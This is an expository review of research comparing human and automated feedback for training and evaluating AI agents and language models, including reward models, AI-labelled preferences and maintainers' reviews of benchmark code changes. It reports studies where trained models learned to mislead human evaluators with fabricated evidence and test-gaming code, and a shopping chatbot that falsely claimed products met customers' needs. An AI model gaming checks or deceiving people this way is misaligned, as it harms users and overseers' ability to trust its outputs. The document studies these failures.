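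As with language models, human feedback needs to be renewed as the agent changes. Abramson and colleagues tested repeated rounds of feedback on a tower-building task. After a first round of 55,000 sessions, they collected 66,000 more with the improved agent and trained again. The second agent did better than both the first agent and people. But the second reward model was trained on both sets of sessions, so the improvement may come from more data as well as newer data.

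Raters may also mark a necessary detour as a setback. Abramson and colleagues warn that an agent could then avoid the detour even when it is the only way to reach the goal. People who judge one moment at a time may make this mistake for the same reason that a Hanabi player objects to a sacrifice that helps several turns later.

### Which tests predict live evaluations

The same team compared cheaper tests with live human evaluation in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022). They ranked a set of agents by each test and calculated how closely the ranking matched the one from live sessions:

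| Test | Who or what judges success | Rank correlation with live evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| How well the agent predicts recorded human actions | A formula | 0.46 |
| Scripted tasks | A program | 0.64 |
| Fixed scenarios from real sessions | People watching recordings | 0.81 |

The prediction test weights every action equally. Players do nothing most of the time, so an agent can score well by predicting idle moments even if it misses the moment when it has to grasp an object.

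For the fixed scenarios, the researchers replayed the beginning of a session between two people and then let the agent take over. People watched the recordings and marked each attempt as a success or failure. Each agent attempted each of the 160 scenarios ten times. This took less than a sixth of the human time that live evaluation did.

The reported p-values imply that the comparison covered about 19 agents. With so few, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.26 to 0.85 for scripted tasks and from about 0.56 to 0.92 for human-scored scenarios. The scenarios are probably the better guide, but how much better is uncertain. They also differ from the scripted tasks in two ways, because both the requests and the verdicts come from people.

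In live evaluation, people gave somewhat easier instructions to less capable agents, which makes weak agents look better than they are. An automated test could therefore be right even when its ranking differs from the live one. The fixed scenarios avoid this problem by giving every agent the same requests.

Human verdicts on the recordings contained errors too. The researchers reviewed 100 attempts by human players that raters had marked as failures:

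| Reason for the "failure" verdict | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The player didn't try, ran out of time or was clumsy | 59 |
| The rater marked a success as a failure by mistake | 11 |
| The rater applied a very strict standard | 15 |
| The player's answer was ambiguous | 15 |

Strict raters rejected a row of potted plants because some lay on their sides. They may have been pedantic, or the person who asked for the row may have agreed with them. Whoever writes a scripted test for "lift the object" also has to decide how high is high enough, and the test then applies that decision to every attempt.

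### Why an earlier report found agreement

Two years earlier, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2020), in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, had concluded that scripted tasks, human ratings of recordings and live evaluations generally agreed about which agents were better. The difference probably comes from the agents compared. In the 2020 report, agents that couldn't see or couldn't read instructions succeeded in fewer than 5% of recorded attempts. The four main agents, the only ones tested in live sessions, succeeded in about 20%, 37%, 47% and 57%. Almost any sensible test will correctly rank agents that far apart.

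By 2022 the team had many agents that were more capable, and the automated tests were least informative about them. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* recommends using such tests to identify especially bad agents, but warns that the results become too noisy to trust once agents pass a certain level of skill.

Even in 2020, one automated measure gave different results from the others. Agents that had practiced by interacting with another agent were worse at predicting recorded human actions than agents that had only imitated people, but they were better at the scripted tasks, and people judged them more successful.

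The 2020 report also describes a neural network trained to judge success using human ratings of other people's attempts. Its estimates of each agent's overall success rate closely matched human ratings, with an R² of 0.92. It was much less reliable on single attempts by the best agent, scoring 62% on a measure that averages accuracy on successes and accuracy on failures, so that guessing would score 50%. An additional human rater scored about 90% on the same measure, averaged over people's and agents' attempts. A developer could use the network to see that a new agent had improved, but would still need people to judge which of its attempts had succeeded.

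## Training language models with and without human labels

Math problems allow a closer comparison of human and automated rewards than the Playhouse did, because a program can check the final answer and people can check each step of the same solution.

### Checking answers and checking steps

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared training with and without human labels on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They measured how often a model's final answer was wrong, and how often a solution with the right answer contained a step that people marked as wrong. For example, one solution correctly answered that someone uses 12 face masks, but stated in its working that "there are 2 days in a day".

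The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem. Either a majority vote or a *verifier* then chose among them. A verifier is a model trained to predict whether a solution is correct. An outcome verifier learns from checks of the final answer, and a step verifier learns from labels on individual steps. (Researchers usually call these outcome and process reward models.)

| How the model learned | What chose the solution | Wrong final answers | Flawed steps behind right answers |
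|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for right final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitated human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewarded for right final answers | Outcome verifier | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitated human-written solutions | Outcome verifier | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitated human-written solutions | Step verifier | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Rewarded by an outcome verifier | Outcome verifier | 13.8% | 5.5% |

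Models rewarded only for right answers got nearly as many right as models trained to imitate people, but their reasoning was worse. Human labels on steps added little once an outcome verifier was available. They lowered the rate of flawed steps from 4.4% to 3.5%, which is a small change given how much the raters disagreed. The 3.5% figure would fall to 0.5% if only errors that both raters saw were counted, and rise to 6.5% if errors that either rater saw were counted.

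The outcome verifier had apparently learned to check steps without any labels on them. Its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer. In math, a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer, and they warn that the result may not hold in other domains. For example, an assistant may get higher satisfaction scores by manipulating its users.

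In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found that step labels helped more on harder problems. OpenAI had human labelers mark about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. A verifier trained on these labels estimates the probability that each step is correct, then multiplies the probabilities to score the solution. Ten steps at 98% each give a score of 0.82, and lowering one of them to 20% reduces the score to 0.17. Choosing the highest-scoring of many solutions to each problem solved 78.2% of a set of problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. On 234 questions from recent science and math exams, the step verifier's choices were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome verifier and 61.3% for a majority vote.

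The two verifiers had learned from different solutions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step labels. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled version in which their large step verifier replaced the human labelers. They trained three sets of small verifiers on identical solutions. Those that learned where the first mistake was did best, followed by those that learned only whether the large verifier accepted the whole solution. Those that learned from a check of the final answer did worst. Part of the benefit therefore came from locating mistakes, and part from not rewarding solutions that reached the right answer by luck. Because a model replaced the human labelers, the controlled comparison measures the value of step labels in general rather than human labels specifically.

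### What replaced the human step labels

By 2024, researchers were using final answers to label the individual steps of solutions. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes the method, in which a model continues a partial solution several times, and the partial solution counts as correct if any continuation reaches the right answer. To find the first mistake, the program tests the midpoint of the solution, then the midpoint of whichever half contains the mistake, and so on. With 16 steps and 8 continuations per test, this takes about 32 continuations instead of the 128 needed to test every step.

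The method labels a step by estimating the chance of success from that point, which resembles the action value in reinforcement learning, whereas a human labeler judges whether the step itself is correct. The two labels can differ when a step contains an arithmetic slip that a later step happens to repair, or when a correct step leads to a point from which the model can't finish.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team (2025) compared sources of labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They tested each verifier in two ways. In ProcessBench, the verifier had to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there was none. Its score, F1, is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. In the other test, the verifier chose one of eight solutions and was scored only on whether the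 final answer was correct.

| Source of step labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 | Right answers when choosing from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, Math-Shepherd dataset | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Continuations, Qwen's own dataset | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Automated judge, same Qwen dataset | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People, Lightman and colleagues' dataset | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

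The verifier trained on human labels was the best at finding mistakes, and it used the least data. But it did slightly worse on final answers than the verifiers trained on Qwen's automated labels, and all four did worse than a majority vote (66.2%). This is probably because a strict verifier rejects some solutions that reach the right answer through faulty steps, and the final-answer test penalizes those rejections. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues checked solutions with right answers by hand and found faulty steps in a substantial share of them, with a larger share for harder problems. A developer who looked only at final answers would have seen no benefit from human labels.

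The Qwen team then kept only the solutions for which the continuations and the automated judge agreed on where the first mistake was. A verifier trained on a larger dataset filtered this way scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for human labels and 61.2 for the much larger model that had served as the judge. So a developer could outperform the best-known set of human step labels without collecting new ones. The human dataset was smaller and covered only MATH problems, however, so people might still have added something at the same scale. The automated labels also depended on about 500,000 problems with reference answers.

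Training on final-answer checks alone requires no step labels. Uesato and colleagues used this method on the model that had imitated human solutions. Wrong answers fell from 22.3% to 20.2%, but the reasoning did not improve. Flawed steps went from 11.4% to 12.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Newer work also tries to check the steps with programs. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes step labels from Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and uses them to train a verifier that reads ordinary mathematical prose. This extends automated labels to proofs, which have no final answer to compare with a key. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a trained verifier can be fooled, and instead checks each operation against its declared input and output types. This check is exact, but an operation can return the right type of result and still be a poor choice.

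Judging whether a step is useful has been harder to automate than judging whether it is correct. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses a language model to label the steps of a system that searches for information before answering. The research team reviewed 50 of its records and agreed with 84% of the labels. In a separate audit, a frontier model's agreement with the labels was high on answers (kappa 0.82), moderate on searches (0.52) and barely better than chance on reasoning steps (0.12), which were judged on whether they added anything useful. Lightman and colleagues had earlier found the same difficulty with human labelers, and let them mark a valid but unhelpful step as neutral.

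### AI labels for preferences

Most requests to an assistant have no answer key, so the cheap replacement for a human label is another model's opinion. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared the two at Google. They trained one reward model on people's choices and another on choices by PaLM 2, a language model of that time, then used each to train a small assistant. People compared the results with the assistant from before this training:

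| Task | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the earlier assistant | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the earlier assistant | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: answers judged harmless | 76% | 88% |

The earlier assistant gave harmless answers 64% of the time. In direct comparisons on summaries and helpful dialogue, people had no clear preference between the assistant trained with human labels and the one trained with AI labels. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

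PaLM 2's labels may have had an advantage unrelated to what people value. The model judged each pair of answers in both orders and gave a probability, such as 60% for one answer, whereas each human label was a single choice that the same person might not have made on another occasion. The evaluators also ranked answers by overall quality, much as the original labelers had, so answers that appealed to a bias shared by people and PaLM 2 would have counted as successes. The result shows that AI labels could teach an assistant to please such evaluators about as well as human labels could.

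AI labels have also worked well for training classifiers. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) trained models to detect hate speech on TikTok. With 3,800 labels from each source, models trained on the better AI labeler's labels did as well as those trained on human labels, or slightly better. With about 24,800 AI labels, which cost a tenth as much as the human set, three of the four models did better than with human labels, and the fourth did worse.

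### Sending the hard cases to people

A developer can also let a model label everything and ask people about the cases it probably got wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, describe a way to find those cases:

1. GPT-4o labels every preference pair, and a reward model learns from its labels.
2. The researchers rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's label.
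3. They trust the labels at the top of the ranking and reverse those at the very bottom, where the reward model strongly disagrees.
4. People label pairs just above the reversed ones.
5. A new reward model learns from the human labels, each repeated several times, and from the more trustworthy AI labels. The researchers leave out many doubtful pairs, then repeat the process.

The method can find GPT-4o's inconsistent labels because they conflict with the usual GPT-4o pattern that a reward model has learned. If GPT-4o made the same mistake every time, the reward model would learn that too, and the mislabeled pairs would rank near the top. The researchers do show people fewer than 0.1% of the pairs, sampled from the top, to catch gross misunderstandings.

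They tested the method on dialogues from HH-RLHF and on summaries of Reddit posts, using labels that people had already given. Targeted human labels made up 6% of the total for dialogue and 7% for summaries. The final reward model relabeled all the pairs, and an assistant trained on them. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as an automated judge, preferred that assistant to one without preference training:

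| Labels | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% human labels on targeted pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

On this measure, having humans label a small, well-chosen share of the data helped more than having them label all of it. On summaries, full human labeling had little benefit, beating GPT-4o by only one point.

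These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The reward model agreed with 89.6% of held-out human choices on HH-RLHF. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on the same dataset, but its AUC was only 0.789, which normally corresponds to a much lower accuracy. The pairs or labels in this experiment may have been unusually clear. An automated judge also gave the final verdicts, so they don't show that people would prefer the assistant trained on targeted labels.

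*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) instead asks experts for feedback on texts that several models classify differently. The models used this feedback to revise their written instructions for classifying the rest, and the revised instructions worked better than ones that experts had developed by hand. Lightman and colleagues had used an answer check to find solutions that their verifier rated highly but that reached the wrong answer. They showed these solutions to people because the verifier must have missed at least one mistake in each. In their simulation, selecting solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

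### Cleaner data or information about values

Labels from people can be more useful than labels from a model because they contain fewer random errors, even when the labelers know no more than the model about what people want. Suppose that 55% of people prefer answer A, and that a labeler records these preferences but reverses 20% of the labels at random. A then wins 0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 53% of the time, so its lead over an even split shrinks from 5 percentage points to 3. Detecting a lead 0.6 times as large takes 1 / 0.6², or about 2.8 times, as many labels. Removing the errors is therefore equivalent to having about 2.8 times the data.

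More AI labels would fix random errors of this kind, but not errors the AI labeler makes consistently. A consistent error may not be about values. For example, a labeler that can't run code will keep choosing programs that look right but fail. A person who runs those programs adds a fact, which is whether they work.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, have the most informative experiment on this. Skywork, a Chinese AI company, wanted to improve a collection of public preference pairs whose labels were often unreliable. Adding 12 million pairs without checking them failed to improve on the original reward model, which suggests that the problem was more than random error. When language models alone checked a sample of pairs, the reward model's average benchmark score rose by only 0.1 points. People did better, but how much better depended on what they had to work with:

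| What people had when checking the pairs | Average score of the reward model |
|---|---|
| No human checking | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and of what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, code execution and AI assistants, under a strict protocol | 74.2 |

The researchers had first confirmed that the three sets of pairs were similar, with scores at most 0.6 points apart. The gain of 0.4 from unaided judgment is therefore too small to distinguish from a difference between the sets. Most of the total gain of 3.2 points came with the tools and the protocol, which required running a search on factual questions and running the code on programming questions. Those steps add facts and catch careless errors, but they don't obviously add information about what people value. Several of the benchmarks in the score also test objective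 correctness.

People made every final decision under the protocol, and their labels also improved the AI labeler, so this result doesn't show that they could have been left out. When the AI labeler saw similar pairs that people had already checked, the score rose by 0.9 points more than with unguided AI labels. In the full project, people helped produce about a million pairs in the first stage, and models then used those human judgments to sort tens of millions more.

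Xu and colleagues also credit cleaner data for their method's advantage over full human labeling. In their ablation on HH-RLHF, cleaning and human labels worked only in combination. The reward model's accuracy started at 75.0%. After five rounds, it was 75.7% with cleaning but no human labels, 75.8% with human labels but neither cleaning nor repetition, and 87.7% with the full method. Such a gain can't be divided into separate contributions from human labels and cleaning.

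A more direct test would train three reward models that differ only in how they use the pairs on which a person overruled the AI label. The first would leave those pairs out, the second would include only the corrections that a search or a program can confirm, and the third would include all of them. An improvement from the first to the second would come from factual corrections. Only an improvement from the second to the third could reflect information about people's values, though it might instead reflect a shared bias.

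### When training raises approval but not correctness

Training a model on people's judgments can also make those judgments less accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then had people check the results. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program, and they earned more for correct verdicts. The researchers knew the right answers and had a full set of tests for each program.

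| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' errors, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on judgments of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Program passes two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

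Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments. With the first reward model, evaluators were less accurate than random guessing. They spent slightly longer on the programs after training and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not making less effort. The trained models had learned to invent more convincing evidence for wrong answers, and to write tangled programs that passed the tests an evaluator was likely to try. One such program passed all of its evaluator's tests but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set but looked worse, because evaluators could easily find its mistake.

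The programming experiment used no human labels in training. Wen and colleagues had noticed that evaluators usually tried two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests available. This reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.49 for the full set of tests and 0.63 between evaluators themselves. Although the easy tests agreed better with evaluators, models trained on true correctness instead were more accurate and misled people far less often.

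High agreement with hurried judges is therefore weak evidence that a signal is a good training target. The evaluators' approval of wrong outputs was a shared bias, because the payment scheme shows that they were trying to find the truth. The models had only about 7 billion parameters and the evaluators had no AI assistance, so these effects may be larger or smaller today.

### Feedback after the consequences

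If people misjudge an answer because they can't foresee its consequences, a developer can ask them again later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping chatbot. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution, for example, but only the chatbot could see which products had it. A chatbot trained on ratings given at the end of the conversation learned to claim that unsuitable products met the requirement. Another chatbot was trained on ratings that customers gave after they had bought something and found out whether it was suitable.

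No people took part in the training. Llama-3.1-70B, a language model, played the customer, simulated the outcome and chose the better of two conversations. The simulated outcome could be wrong, but the chatbot couldn't improve it by making false claims, because the simulated product didn't depend on what the chatbot said.

The researchers then recruited 200 people, gave them requirements and had each one shop with one of the chatbots. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then return the item, and a return counted as regret. *Utility* was −1 for an unsuitable purchase and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

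| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

People were equally happy with both chatbots at the end of the conversation, but the first chatbot's customers would on average have been better off buying nothing. The chatbot trained on later ratings also scored better on general tests of hallucination, flattery and privacy, even though it was trained only on shopping.

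The later ratings reflected these shoppers' preferences more accurately than the early ones did. But the researchers had assigned the requirements and knew every product's features, so a program could have computed the reward from the utility formula without any ratings. Liang and colleagues showed that a judge should see the outcome, but not that the judge adds anything to it. The rating would matter more if a shopper had several competing wishes, or learned from using the television that 8K resolution was not worth the price.

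### Combining checks and preferences

Developers often combine automated checks with learned preferences because each misses something. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes learned reward models as a supplement to outcome checks. Reward models can give the model being trained partial credit when a check returns only pass or fail.

How a developer combines test results with human judgments affects what the model learns. Suppose program A passes its tests and gets 0.3 for readability, while program B fails and gets 0.9. If passing is worth 1 point and the developer adds the two scores, A wins by 1.3 to 0.9. If readability counts double, B wins by 1.8 to 1.6, and the model learns to write readable programs that don't work. Counting readability only for programs that pass would prevent this when the tests can find the faults. Wen and colleagues'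 misleading programs would have passed a check that used the same two tests.

A second source of labels helps most when its errors differ from those of the first. Lee, Phatale and colleagues combined human and AI preference labels and found no improvement over human labels alone, though they thought other ways of combining them might work. The Qwen team's two sources differed more, because one continued a solution to its end and the other was a judge that read the steps. The two agreed on about 40% of the same 860,000 examples. A verifier trained on only those examples found mistakes much better than one trained on all the continuation labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

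A developer can find out what each part of a mixed reward contributes by removing one part at a time and retraining. The answer depends on the final test, as it did in the Qwen team's comparison of label sources.

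## Expert review of work that has passed automated tests

Coding benchmarks usually count a change to a program as a success if it passes the tests. In a study published in March 2026, METR asked maintainers of the software whether they would accept such changes.

The changes came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, an agent receives a report of a bug or missing feature and the project's code from before the fix. Its change succeeds if the code then passes the tests for the real fix, which the agent never sees, and still passes the tests it passed before.

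METR recruited two maintainers of scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one of Sphinx (a documentation generator), and one of pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 changes by five models, from an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the tests, and METR used the other 31 for a separate check. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously merged into their official code. METR didn't reveal who had written each change, but a maintainer might have recognized an old one or guessed the author from the style.

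The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, as they normally do, but without the project's automatic tests and style checks. METR told them that the changes had passed a test-based grader. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favored the agents.

### Scaling by the human-written changes

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, though all of those changes pass the benchmark's tests. A figure of 100% for human work is therefore the test pass rate, not the maintainers' acceptance rate.

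METR divides each model's acceptance rate by this 68%. If maintainers would accept 34% of a model's attempts, the model's scaled rate is 34 / 68 = 50%, which means they accept its attempts half as often as work that had previously been merged. METR counts attempts that failed the tests as rejected.

On average, the models' acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below their test pass rate. Scaling the acceptance rate by dividing it by 0.68 reduced the gap to 24.2 points. These gaps imply that about 57.6% of attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have accepted about 22.7%, or 33.4% after scaling.

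The maintainers accepted about 39% of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human-written ones. Scaling by the human acceptance rate raises the AI figure to 58%. The corresponding rejection rate is 42%, which METR describes as roughly half.

The 68% is uncertain because it comes from 47 changes. The true rate could plausibly be between 54% and 80%, which would put the scaled gap between about 16 and 29 points. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. But inconsistent reviewing alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because maintainers would have to accept only about 39% of human work for that to be true.

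The division also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad change. The division is the same two-rate correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply to automated judges, with the rejection rate for bad work set to 100%. If maintainers accepted 10% of bad changes, about 51% of the AI-written changes that passed the tests would be good enough, instead of 58%.

### Why maintainers rejected code that was once merged

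A maintainer may reject a change one day and accept it another, or may be stricter than the colleague who originally merged it. The project's standards may also have risen since then. A reviewer who sees an old change without the original discussion may not know the reason for an odd choice.

Which gap a developer should use depends on why maintainers rejected the old human code. If the rejections are noise, or depend on which maintainer reviews the code, AI-written changes are subject to the same chance and the scaled gap of 24.2 points is fairer. If standards have risen, a project would have good reason to refuse the old human code today. In that case, the raw gap of 34.9 points better describes an agent's chances of getting its code merged now, while the scaled gap compares the agent's code with what people could once get merged.

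METR also asked the maintainers to rate how close each change was to being mergeable, from 0% to 100%. The human-written changes averaged about 90%. METR concludes that the final decision is partly subjective. However, maintainers could give the same ratings if their project had since adopted a few new rules, because old code would need only small repairs to comply.

The progress ratings are more useful for checking whether the agents also failed only on small points. METR repeated its analysis, counting a change as a success if it was at least about 80% of the way there. The raw gap fell from 34.9 to 23.8 points, which implies the following rates among changes that had passed the tests:

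| | AI-written | Human-written and once merged |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | about 39% | 68% |
| At least about 80% of the way to mergeable | about 59% | about 85% |

By this standard, about half of the rejected human-written changes were near misses, compared with about a third of the rejected AI-written ones. About 41% of the AI-written changes fell below the 80% mark, compared with 15% of the human-written ones. Reviewers' fussiness about final details therefore explains only part of the difference.

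METR would need repeated reviews of the same change, by one maintainer and by several, to separate noise from changed standards. It had two maintainers for scikit-learn but divided the changes between them. Sphinx and pytest had one each, so METR could not tell a strict reviewer from a strict project. The scaled gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest, and the pytest figure may largely reflect one person's standards.

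### What the maintainers objected to

The maintainer gave one main reason for each rejection. Some changes contained bugs or didn't fix the reported problem. Others fixed it but broke something else in the project. Most of the remaining objections were about code quality, for example that the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

Better tests could catch the broken functions and the damage to other code, so these rejections show a weakness in this set of tests rather than a limit of testing in general. For example, when a maintainer notices that a fix fails on an empty list, somebody can write a test for that case, and nobody has to check for that fault by hand again.

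Objections about code quality are harder to turn into tests, but some of them probably don't need a person either. A project's own style checker, which METR's maintainers had to work without, can flag a badly formatted line. Judging whether a function is needlessly complicated or belongs in another file usually takes someone who knows the project.

The mix of faults varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes that passed without solving the problem. The acceptance rate hardly rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but many attempts that would have failed the tests now passed them and failed only on quality. A count of accepted changes would not show this improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

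METR also expressed the gap in terms of the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long a person would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant the maintainers' approval. These figures are rough because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length.

METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally receives comments and revises. Many objections to quality are easy to act on, and METR thinks better prompting could have prevented a good number of them. All five models are more than a year old. METR found weak signs that acceptance was improving 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. But the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only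 models that were the best available at their release.

### Tests that reject good work

METR assumed that a change that fails the tests would also fail a review. To check this, the maintainers reviewed the 31 failed changes, which covered 27 problems. The tests had rejected a valid change for only one of those problems.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) seems to contradict this. OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's problems, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each, and found serious flaws in the tests or problem descriptions of 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required the solution to be written in a particular way. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails.

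In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that nobody had requested. In one example, the problem described was that a function for finding roots in modular arithmetic misses the root zero. The original programmer had fixed two other problems in the same change, and the tests check all three fixes. Models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

The two results differ largely because of how METR and OpenAI chose their samples. OpenAI selected problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and faulty tests are one reason a good model keeps failing. Even if the other 362 problems had no flaws, the 82 flawed ones would make up 16% of the benchmark, more than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had estimated earlier.

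METR's maintainers judged whether a particular failed change was good, while OpenAI's engineers judged whether a problem's tests could reject a good change. Both findings can be correct, because a flawed test also rejects plenty of bad code. METR's check was small and not random, and accepting 1 of 27 failed changes is compatible with a true acceptance rate as high as about 19%. At that rate, the raw gap would fall from 34.9 to about 27 points, which is still large.

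OpenAI found that models had seen some of the answers during training. One problem's tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't mention. While working on it, GPT-5.2 recalled from the software's release notes that a later version had introduced this parameter. Such memorization can raise a test score without any gain in skill. It may also make maintainers more likely to accept a change, since a model that has memorized the official fix will write code that resembles the project's own.

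OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 to be broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews identified 249 as broken.

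The engineers and the agents differed most over tests that check too little, which let incomplete work pass. The engineers identified this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. The engineers may have noticed gaps the agents missed, or they may have expected more of a test, but the counts don't show which.

### Writing the maintainers' standards down

FrontierCode, the benchmark with the LOG_WARNING task, was created by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Some of the maintainers' written criteria are *blockers*, which they would insist on before merging, and a submission that fails any of them scores zero. A submission that meets them all receives a weighted score that also counts less important criteria, such as readability.

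Lu and colleagues describe several ways to automate checks that once needed a reviewer. The grader checks an agent's own tests by running them on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. It can also limit which files a change touches and how many lines it adds. When a solution uses an unexpected function name, a language model adapts the tests to fit, which would avoid the `get_annotation` problem.

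The maintainers also looked for flaws in their own criteria. Each wrote a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution to see if it could pass, and a valid but unusual one to see if it would fail. They then wrote four solutions of different quality to check that the scores distinguished between them.

This work took more than 40 hours of human time per task, so the 150 tasks of the first version required at least 6,000 hours. If an ordinary review of one submission takes half an hour, reviewers could complete 12,000 reviews in the same time. Testing one model five times on every task produces 750 submissions, so the criteria save human time only after about 16 such tests.

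Written criteria remove much of the variation in a reviewer's verdicts from one occasion to the next, since a program applies them the same way each time, but they still reflect their author's personal standards. A maintainer who dislikes long functions can make them grounds for rejection, and this will then count against every model. Other people review the criteria, which should remove the oddest ones. A stricter check would be to give submissions that meet every criterion to maintainers who didn't help write the criteria, and see how many they would merge.

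Outsiders can't easily do this, because Lu and colleagues keep the tasks private so that models can't train on them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, which reviews an updated version of the benchmark, rates it "Not enough info". Lu and colleagues report that the benchmark passes bad solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro, but SWE-Bench Pro is a modest standard, given what OpenAI found there.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness, meaning requirements that an agent should infer. For example, if a bug reported in one part of a program also exists in a similar part, the agent should fix both.

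Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at release, 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on version 1.1. GPT-6 Astra fell from 53.3% to 42.8%. SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%, and dropped from third to sixth among the eight models that Cognition compared. These scores are averages of points, so 45.5% doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of the submissions. The tasks and the criteria changed together, so the scores can't show how much of each drop came from higher standards.

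Cognition's reviewers often found edge cases that the projects' merged solutions had overlooked. In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the merged one. During one automated audit, an AI agent found a security flaw in a project's official code, and people then confirmed and reported it. Merged code can therefore have real faults, so some of the human-written changes that METR's maintainers rejected may have deserved rejection.

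### Hand-graded work at Epoch AI

Criteria as specific as FrontierCode's each apply to only one task. Epoch AI has tried a broader standard, giving models tasks from its own work and grading the results as it would grade an employee's work.

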